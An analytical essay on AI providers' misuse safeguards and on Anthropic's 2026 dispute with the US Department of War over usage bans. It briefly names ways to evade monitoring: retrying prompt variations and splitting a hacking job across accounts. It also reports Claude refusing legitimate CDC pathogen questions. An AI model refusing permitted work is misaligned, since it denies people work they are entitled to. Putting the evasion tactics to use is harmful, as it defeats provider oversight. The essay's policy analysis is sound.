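Few small hospitals have a team of testers. Anthropic tells organisations that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm apply, and the firm then needs a further approval to work for clients. The firm may run Claude on the hospital's behalf and hand over finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, but the hospital may not prompt the model or see its raw output. Anthropic's process and Microsoft's approval of customers for face recognition both begin with a stated use, but only Anthropic's restriction is partly visible in how the customer's service works.

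### Safeguards built into a product

A provider can limit what customers do with a powerful model instead of guessing why they want it. Claude Security, an Anthropic product, scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests fixes for a person to review. It runs on Mythos 5.1, which most of its customers could not use directly.

The hospital's engineer could use such a product without joining a vetting programme. A thief with a copy of the hospital's code could use it too, but would get a list of flaws and repairs rather than an assistant that would help with the rest of the attack. Anthropic applies the same idea to other companies' products. It accepts applications for defensive tools whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output, but not yet for products whose users can prompt the model.

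Some of OpenAI's safeguards depend on which API receives the request. GPT-6.1 Terra always has standard safeguards on the Chat Completions API, so an approved customer that wants fewer refusals has to use the Responses API.

A narrow product is easier to control because it lacks much of the range that makes a language model useful. A hospital that also wanted help with discharge letters, staff rotas and insurance claims would need either many narrow products or a general one, and with a general one it is again hard to tell proper uses from improper ones.

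### Two customers with the wrong safeguards

In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that Claude refused some of its prompts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California attributed the refusals to the CDC's use of the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov, the government version. Disease researchers presumably have to ask about dangerous pathogens, and safeguards meant to stop bioterrorists could easily block those questions.

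When Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with the government and outside partners so that the CDC could use the model for its mission. The judge found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or was unhappy with the solution. Anthropic had good reason to trust the CDC, but the safeguards could not reflect that until someone matched the agency with the right settings. A small public health charity with the same questions might have waited much longer.

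The second case involved possible gaps in safeguards. McQue's NPR story, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), describes a test of seven chatbots before the US midterm elections. The consultancy Dewey Square Group ran the test for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises NPR's story, reports that in the October results, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter. Claude gave wrong or outdated information on voting one time in three. One of its answers gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

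According to McQue, Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. That is plausible, because the company that runs a consumer app can add instructions, a web search or a link to an official voting site before the model answers. Developers who call the model directly have to add these themselves. But the nonprofit said it got comparable results on Claude's website, so missing safeguards probably don't explain most of the errors.

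Even so, Anthropic's answer raises a problem for people who use a chatbot built by another company. The usage policy for both routes forbids misleading people about voting procedures, but the technical protections may differ. A voter using a local newspaper's chatbot could not tell which protections the newspaper had added, and might not know that the chatbot runs on Claude.

### What a prompt cannot prove

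Anthropic forbids "any request with stated malicious intent" at every level of its programme for security work, though few attackers state their intent. Its usage policy also forbids compiling information on someone to harass or surveil them, but allows for journalism. A reporter and a stalker could ask for the same summary of a stranger's public posts.

The hospital clerk helping an immigration officer would not need to mislead the model, because "Write a letter asking Omar Haddad to confirm his address" is ordinary office work, whoever reads the reply. A single request seldom contains evidence of the officer's involvement, but the clerk might reveal it in a long conversation, or an agent handling the whole task might come across an email from the officer.

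Classifiers are better at recognising a request's subject than its purpose. A provider can restrict nearly all advanced biology, because the wording of a question about viruses reveals its subject, and then restore access for biologists it has checked. It could not do the same for deportation without blocking address lists, letters and maps for everyone. The strictest safeguards on Fable therefore protect against a few unusual and very dangerous activities, whereas most of the repurposing in earlier cases consisted of ordinary searches.

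### Logs that the customer keeps

Some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one gets through, or split a hacking job between several accounts so that each part looks innocent. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began to require 30-day storage of requests and answers for all models of that class. The rule also covered business customers with "zero data retention", under which the provider discards requests and answers once it has processed them.

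Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says employees cannot read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited circumstances, such as after an automated alert, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic can therefore read customer content in those circumstances, which Microsoft could not do when it investigated Unit 8200 because it had promised not to read its customer's content.

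Banks and other regulated businesses found the rule hard to accept. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the compromise Anthropic worked out with more than 100 of them. The customer stores the data in its own cloud account, and Anthropic's software scans them for signs of serious misuse. The alerts go to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* told security managers that they must now provide the staff to handle the alerts. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*.

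The compromise works for misuse that the customer also wants to stop. If a criminal used a stolen password, for example, a bank would want to investigate the alert. But if a hospital's managers had approved the misuse, the alert would go to the organisation responsible for it, as it does with Palantir's audit logs. One customer praised the new safeguards because they "put us in the driver's seat".

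The system was not yet generally available when Fable 5.2 came out in November 2026. Until it is, eligible customers can use the model with zero data retention. Anthropic can still block individual requests from these customers, but for now it has given up comparing their requests with others, which it describes as necessary to catch the most sophisticated misuse. It presumably judged that large, well-known companies were unlikely to attack anyone.

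### Companies between the provider and the user

Many customers buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic's usage policy covers these customers and the people who use their products, but Anthropic may know very little about either group. Under the terms for Claude on Google's Vertex service (Anthropic, 2024), Anthropic received data on how much each customer used the model, but not on what the customer wrote. The terms required each customer to make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that its own users followed the policy.

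Before Anthropic relaxes safeguards for a security team that uses Claude through Google's Agent Platform, the team must now link its Google project to an Anthropic account, accept an additional safety agreement and turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location. Access to the programme for relaxed safeguards is more limited on Amazon's Bedrock service because Bedrock does not yet support human review of automated alerts. Two customers that Anthropic trusts equally can therefore have different permissions because their resellers' systems differ.

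Providers may also be unable to distinguish between customers who use a model through another company's product. Suppose a software firm sells an assistant to 300 hospitals and sends all their requests through one account. If the firm does not label requests by hospital, the provider cannot apply different rules to different hospitals. Suspending the account over one hospital's misuse would also cut off the other 299. The provider could ask the firm to find and remove the offender, but it would then depend on the firm's logs and willingness to lose a customer.

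Anthropic and OpenAI avoid part of this problem by not allowing vetted access in most products for outsiders. The restriction covers only the capabilities they consider most dangerous, and other companies' products use ordinary versions of their models every day.

### The same safeguard for everyone

A provider loses nearly all of these controls if it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without an account, and the provider can't screen that use with its classifiers or read logs of it. The only technical safeguards left are those the developer built into the model during training.

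Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, has published the weights of its Kimi models. A company like this could remove material about cyberattacks from a new model's training data before releasing the weights.

The model would probably be worse at hacking for every user. The hospital's engineer would lose the same help as the thief, and the company could not restore it to only one of them through the public weights. Someone with the necessary skill could also train the model further on the missing material, and a thief might have more reason to pay for that than a hospital.

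Unlike the other safeguards, removing knowledge from a model during training doesn't require anyone to identify the customer, read a log or win a contract dispute, and it keeps working on a computer with no outside connection. It suits knowledge that almost no customer needs. It is a poor way to enforce a rule about patients' addresses, because every office needs a model that can read and sort addresses.

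### Models and data platforms, control by control

| Control | Data platform | AI model on the provider's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The NHS contract restricts the vendor closely and the customer loosely | The usage policy lists forbidden uses in detail, with exceptions for some governments |
| Choice of customer | The vendor mostly accepts or refuses the whole organisation | The provider can also vet customers for a single capability |
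| Access rules | They limit which people can open which data | They limit which accounts can use which models, and on which subjects |
| Content of a request | The software can ask for a reason, but ordinary access rules do not assess it | Classifiers and training can stop a request that reveals a forbidden aim |
| Origin of data | Markings follow data into new tables | Text in a prompt has no reliable label unless other software supplies one |
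| Logs | The customer usually holds a record of who opened what | The provider may hold requests and answers for a limited time, or leave them with the customer |
| Stopping one use | The vendor often cannot stop it without disrupting other work | The provider can tighten a classifier or withdraw one capability |

The biggest differences are in the rows on content and origin. Suppose the hospital connects a language model to its records in Foundry. If the clerk asks where officers should wait tonight to detain Omar Haddad, the model can refuse because of what the clerk wrote. Foundry's access rules would check whether the clerk is allowed to open the address, regardless of the wording of the request.

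If the clerk asks only for Haddad's latest address, the model has little reason to refuse, because the address alone does not show that Haddad gave it to a hospital for appointment letters. Foundry could still block the request if the address had a marking that the clerk did not have access to, even after an analyst had copied the address into another table.

To join the two controls, the platform would have to send its markings to the model along with the text. A classifier could then apply a stricter rule to hospital addresses than to addresses from a public directory, and block requests to map the hospital addresses for an outside agency. The platform company and the model provider would have to agree on what each marking meant, and the provider would have to stop customers from altering the markings on the way to the model. The hospital would still choose which data to mark, and it could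 send the same addresses to another company's model without markings.

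## Military contracts for AI models and the Anthropic dispute

In 2026 the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) objected to two of Anthropic's rules. It wanted an "any lawful use" clause, which lets a government customer use a product for anything the law permits. A hospital that dislikes a model provider's rules can buy from another company, but the Department went further by labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk and telling its own contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic.

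### Two bans that only the customer could check

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Department began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, on platforms that Anthropic's partners run. The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations.

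It still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a D.C. Circuit appeals ruling in the later litigation, describes the second ban as meant to prevent a model from identifying an object as a military target, deciding that the conditions for an attack were met, and launching the strike itself.

Anthropic could enforce these bans only through the contract, because it could not see the Department's prompts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also found it undisputed that Claude Gov gave each prompt a risk score, that Anthropic could not read the scores, and that the scoring software could not block or change an answer. Anthropic could not alter or shut down a deployed model. It could only supply a replacement, which the Department and its cloud providers would test before use.

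Suppose a military analyst buys phone location records from a data broker and asks Claude Gov to list everyone who attended three protests. The request probably breaks the ban on mass surveillance. Claude might refuse, if its training covered the case. If it answered, the Department's systems might record a high risk score, but Anthropic would never find out. Microsoft, by contrast, could at least check its own billing records when it suspended some of the Israeli military's subscriptions.

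The partners were intermediaries between Anthropic and the Department because they were the ones who had agreed to the usage policy. To enforce a ban, Anthropic might have needed help from a partner that wanted to keep the Department as a customer.

These terms caused no trouble for most of 2025. The Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

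### From a memorandum to a ban

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform. The Department asked Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but the two bans. From December to early March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

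On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, made the request a procurement rule. His memorandum on AI strategy ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Department contract for AI services. The rule is departmental policy, not an act of Congress, so a later secretary could withdraw it. While it is in force, a supplier that wants a use-specific safeguard has to ask for an exception.

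A US military raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January made the negotiation harder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports in the court record that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the raid. Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor had made the Department doubt whether the software would keep working.

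Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Department that the company had no objection to the use. The administrative record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about the law, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Asking a question is very different from switching Claude off, which Anthropic couldn't have done. But an officer planning the next raid would reasonably want to know why the supplier was asking.

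Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's undisputed account, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions, even though that would mean treating a supposed security risk as essential.

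Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the access the Department wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Department and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed the Department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

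Read literally, that order would have barred a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude to answer customer emails. The government later conceded that no statute authorised the order.

Michael signed a four-page risk memorandum afterwards, on 2 March. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the latest draft contract.

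More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm. The company estimated that the measures, if they stood, could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. In court, the Justice Department described the designation much more narrowly than Hegseth had. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers said that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Department. The designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a national security system, though the Department could forbid that separately. That gap is strange if the Department feared sabotage, because code from a sabotaged model could be as dangerous as the model itself.

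### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Department on 27 February, the day of the ban, and published part of the text. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The first two are roughly those Anthropic had refused to give up. But OpenAI accepted the clause Anthropic had rejected, which lets the Department use the system "for all lawful purposes". The contract states this permission before it lists any limits.

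OpenAI's wording bars the system from controlling autonomous weapons by itself only where a law, a regulation or the Department's own policy requires human control. Anthropic's ban applied regardless of the Department's policy. If the Department decided that a certain class of drone needed no human control, and no law or regulation required it, OpenAI's restriction would appear not to cover that drone.

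OpenAI answers that its contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes cannot loosen the limits. The published wording supports this only in part. It cites the January 2023 version of the Department's directive on autonomous weapons. But it identifies the surveillance statutes by the year Congress passed them, which doesn't clearly exclude later amendments, and it gives no date for "Department policy". Other parts of the contract may settle the point, but a judge with only the published clauses could read them either way.

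The surveillance clause originally prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On 2 March OpenAI announced stronger language that bars anyone from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including tracking them with commercially bought data. That covers the analyst's list of protesters almost exactly. But because the ban applies only to intentional surveillance, the analyst could say that the target was a foreign agent and that thousands of Americans' records were in the file by accident. The Department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

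OpenAI differs from Anthropic more in how it enforces its limits than in how it words them. It supplies its models only through the cloud, runs and updates its own classifiers, and involves engineers and safety researchers with security clearances in the work. It says this arrangement lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines. Anthropic had no way to verify this with Claude Gov.

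A classifier might well flag a request to list people at a protest, but it would have more trouble if the analyst uploaded three tables of device numbers and asked which numbers appeared in all of them. A cleared engineer who knew the project could recognise what the tables were. But OpenAI has not explained in its announcement what that engineer could do next, or whom outside the Department they could tell about a classified project.

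OpenAI also argues that supplying its models only through the cloud rules out fully autonomous weapons, because those would need a model running on the weapon itself. This is true of a drone that has to keep fighting after an enemy jams its radio, but a drone with a working data link could send pictures to a model in a data centre and receive an order to fire. The autonomous strike that the D.C. Circuit described would not require a model on board.

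OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Department broke the terms, but that it doesn't expect this to happen. Termination is a real remedy, but OpenAI would have to give up the whole contract over one forbidden use, knowing how the Department had treated Anthropic, the last supplier to refuse it.

OpenAI and Anthropic have criticized each other's safeguards. OpenAI wrote that other labs had "relied primarily on usage policies", which fairly describes Anthropic's position on the Department's systems. In an internal memo published by the news site The Information, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". That seems too harsh, since being able to watch for misuse improves a provider's chance of finding it. Despite these criticisms, OpenAI asked the government to offer all AI companies the same terms and told it that Anthropic did not deserve the supply chain label.

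### Google's terms, and who decides what is lawful

The public knows about Google's agreement with the Department only from press reports. According to these reports, Google cannot veto lawful uses and must help the government adjust the filters on its models. This duty has an innocent purpose, because an army medic who asks how to treat nerve agent poisoning shouldn't get a refusal meant for terrorists. But it could also require Google to relax a filter that was blocking the analyst's search. OpenAI says it keeps full control of its filters.

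| | Anthropic, before the ban | OpenAI, as amended in March 2026 | Google, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | Bans mass surveillance, lawful or not | Bans intentional domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" | No veto if the use is lawful |
| Autonomous weapons | Bans lethal autonomous warfare, lawful or not | Bans independent control of weapons where law or Department policy requires a human | No veto if the use is lawful |
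| Who interprets the limits | The Department in practice, because Anthropic cannot see the use | The Department first; OpenAI can disagree and terminate | The government |
| Who can verify compliance | The Department | The Department, and OpenAI through its classifiers and cleared staff | The government; Google's own view is unclear |
| Who controls the filters | Claude Gov's scoring software cannot block anything | OpenAI | Google, with a duty to help the government adjust them |
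| What the supplier can do about a breach | Make a contract claim, or withhold the next model | Terminate the contract | Presumably object only if the use is unlawful |

Under an "any lawful use" clause, the Department's own lawyers decide first what is lawful, often for a secret project. A court might eventually disagree with them, but only if someone with the right to sue learns of the project. The protesters on the analyst's list would not know the list existed. A supplier with cleared staff has some chance of noticing such a project, so the clause is less one-sided in OpenAI's contract than it would be on a closed network.

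Anthropic's terms avoided part of this problem because its two bans did not depend on the law. But someone still had to decide whether a given search was "mass" surveillance, or whether a weapon with a human watching the screen was "autonomous". Only the Department could see what its users were doing, so its officials would have made those decisions too, at least until a leak made them public.

### The argument over a supplier's veto

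Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. A serious argument about accountability underlies this accusation. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off money for a war or forbid a weapon, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives. They also usually lack the classified information that would explain why an operation is necessary.

Private bans also cause practical problems in an emergency. Michael told the court that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. Anthropic presumably meant this as flexibility, but an officer with four minutes to respond to a missile attack could lose most of that time trying to reach the company. If a weapon system contained parts from five suppliers, each with its own bans, the officer would also have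 to remember which bans applied to which part.

Anthropic replies that language models make errors their developers do not fully understand, and that a company that has tested its model may know it isn't reliable enough to choose whom to kill. Amodei told the Department that he based his proposed limits on the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and was not second-guessing its expertise in running operations. Similarly, an engineering firm that rates a crane for ten tonnes isn't taking over the building site, even if the builder wants to lift more.

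A supplier that announces its limits before signing also leaves the customer free to go elsewhere. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another company, and Hegseth said there were many to choose from. Anthropic withheld its product for two uses, which would give it a veto over an operation only if no other company sold a substitute.

The reliability argument is much stronger against AI weapons than against AI surveillance. As models become more accurate, the case against letting them select targets weakens, and Anthropic's own reasoning would eventually require it to reconsider that ban. But a model that sorts location records perfectly is more dangerous to protesters than one that makes mistakes. Amodei did warn that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, but his main objection was that AI makes possible a kind of surveillance that existing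 law "was not written to address".

That is a political judgment, and a government can fairly say that legislators should make it. Leaving the decision to officials is also riskiest here, because the people under surveillance may include those officials' critics and opponents. Congress could resolve this by writing both bans into law. The bans would then bind the Department whichever company it bought from, and no supplier would lose business by insisting on them. Until then, a supplier's refusal mostly affects which company the Department buys from.

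Being able to choose among suppliers matters less if they all refuse the same uses. OpenAI wrote that several leading labs generally share its red lines. If every good model came with the same two bans, the companies would be restricting what an elected government could lawfully do, and Hegseth's complaint would have much more force. The January memorandum makes sense as a way to prevent this, because it sets one term for every supplier before they can settle on their own terms.

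The Department could have declined to renew a contract and bought from OpenAI without punishing Anthropic, which would then have had little to complain about. The litigation is about the punitive measures the Department took beyond that.

### Two statutes, two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws. Congress allows only the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit to hear challenges under the newer one, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March, one there and one in San Francisco.

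Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She held that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it a fair chance to respond, and misused the older statute. Anthropic lost only its separate claim about the limits of presidential power and some claims against agencies that had done little or nothing.

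Lin relied heavily on the Department's own documents. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Department's rules called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it himself while negotiating the contract. The statute requires a discussion of milder measures, but nobody had recorded one.

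The Department's explanation also changed. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. A week later, after Anthropic had submitted evidence that it had no such access, he wrote only about the risk in future updates. The Department's lawyers eventually said that real-time access was not its "true concern". Lin concluded that many technology companies posed the remaining risk, that a supplier could hide something in a new version, and that Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and argued in public.

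The D.C. Circuit had been less receptive from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military technology during a conflict. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that, at the hearing on 19 May, two of the three judges questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all. Those two, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, ruled for the Department on 25 September, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

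Much of the difference between the rulings comes from the wording of the statutes:

| | San Francisco, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which dates from 2010–11 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from 2018 |
| Whose acts create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Acts it covers | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, or otherwise *subverting* a system | The same first two, extracting data, or otherwise *manipulating* a product |
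| Anthropic's control over Claude | It cannot reach a deployed model, and the Department tests each new one | It shapes each new version through training |
| Why the Department acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Notice to Anthropic | The Department had to give it first | Notice afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld |

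Under the older law, Lin asked whether Anthropic was an adversary that might secretly subvert a military system, and a company that states its restrictions openly in a contract does not look like one. The newer law has no such requirement. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, explains how the majority read it. The majority wrote that the test is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". It took "manipulate" to mean controlling something skilfully, for good or bad reasons, and to "deny" a function to mean declining to allow it. Under those definitions, a developer that trains a model to refuse certain tasks does both.

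Henderson thought this reading ignored the words around "manipulate." The word comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, so she took it to mean deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority didn't dispute Lin's conclusions about the narrower law but held that those conclusions did not control the case under the broader law.

Lin also focused on the model the Department already had. Anthropic could not change it, and the Department decided when to accept a replacement. The D.C. Circuit focused instead on the replacement. Anthropic trains each version to follow a written constitution and to refuse some tasks, and these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The CDC's refused prompts, which the Department cited repeatedly in San Francisco, came from the ordinary commercial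 model. The Department could keep an old version it trusted, but not for long, because the field changes so quickly.

Both descriptions are accurate. Lin pointed out that the Department and its cloud providers test every new model on realistic prompts, and that the government had produced no evidence that these tests were inadequate. Such tests should catch a model that often refuses ordinary military work. They are less likely to catch a refusal that appears only in a rare situation, and many such situations arise in war. The same would be true of a model from OpenAI or Google.

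The statutes do not explain why the courts disagreed about free speech. Lin had more to consider, including Trump's order and Hegseth's commercial boycott, which were much easier to see as punishment than the exclusion alone. But both courts considered Michael's memorandum and the same failed negotiation. The D.C. Circuit found that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. Lin had a good answer, because the Department's lawyers had told her that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model regardless of what the contract said. If so, signing the contract on 27 February would not have removed the risk.

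### What the appeals ruling means for other suppliers

If refusing a task counts as "denying" a function, OpenAI's arrangement seems to fit the 2018 definition at least as well as Anthropic's did. OpenAI runs its models in the cloud and can update its classifiers while the Department is using them, whereas Anthropic could make such changes only with its next model. The Department accepted OpenAI's controls but excluded Anthropic, which suggests that it cared more about whether a company had agreed to the clause than whether the company could interfere.

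The statute doesn't require the Department to treat similar suppliers alike. It allows a secretary to exclude a product after finding that doing so is necessary for national security and that no milder measure is reasonably available. The majority was willing to accept a quick, complete end to the use of Claude instead of a slow study of how each contractor used it. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

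Her warning may overstate how far the ruling goes. The majority relied on the combination of Anthropic's power to shape the model, earlier refusals, and a dispute that had arisen over a live operation. A court might treat a supplier without that history differently. But a company deciding whether to insist on a ban will consider its own risk of being designated, and a small one might not survive the months between a social media post and a judgment. The ruling's lasting effect could be to deter suppliers from proposing bans.

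The majority's reasoning also penalises the safeguard that works best where a supplier has no access. On a classified network, Anthropic could not read logs, run its own filters or suspend an account, but a refusal it had trained into the model would still work. The majority treated this kind of training as the source of the risk. That gives a supplier that wants to avoid trouble a reason to put its limits in the contract rather than in the model, even though the Department can ignore contract limits without the supplier knowing.

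On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that an American company has received less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations. The comparison has some basis in earlier cases, in which the same court required the government to give such groups notice and a chance to respond before designating them, unless it could show a specific need for speed.

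The court had not ruled on the petition by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the exclusion under the 2018 law stands, but Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the wider boycott.

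A complete victory would clear Anthropic's name and let contractors use Claude in military systems again. It would not restore the two bans, because Lin's judgment leaves the Department free to lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic and buy only from companies that accept "any lawful use".
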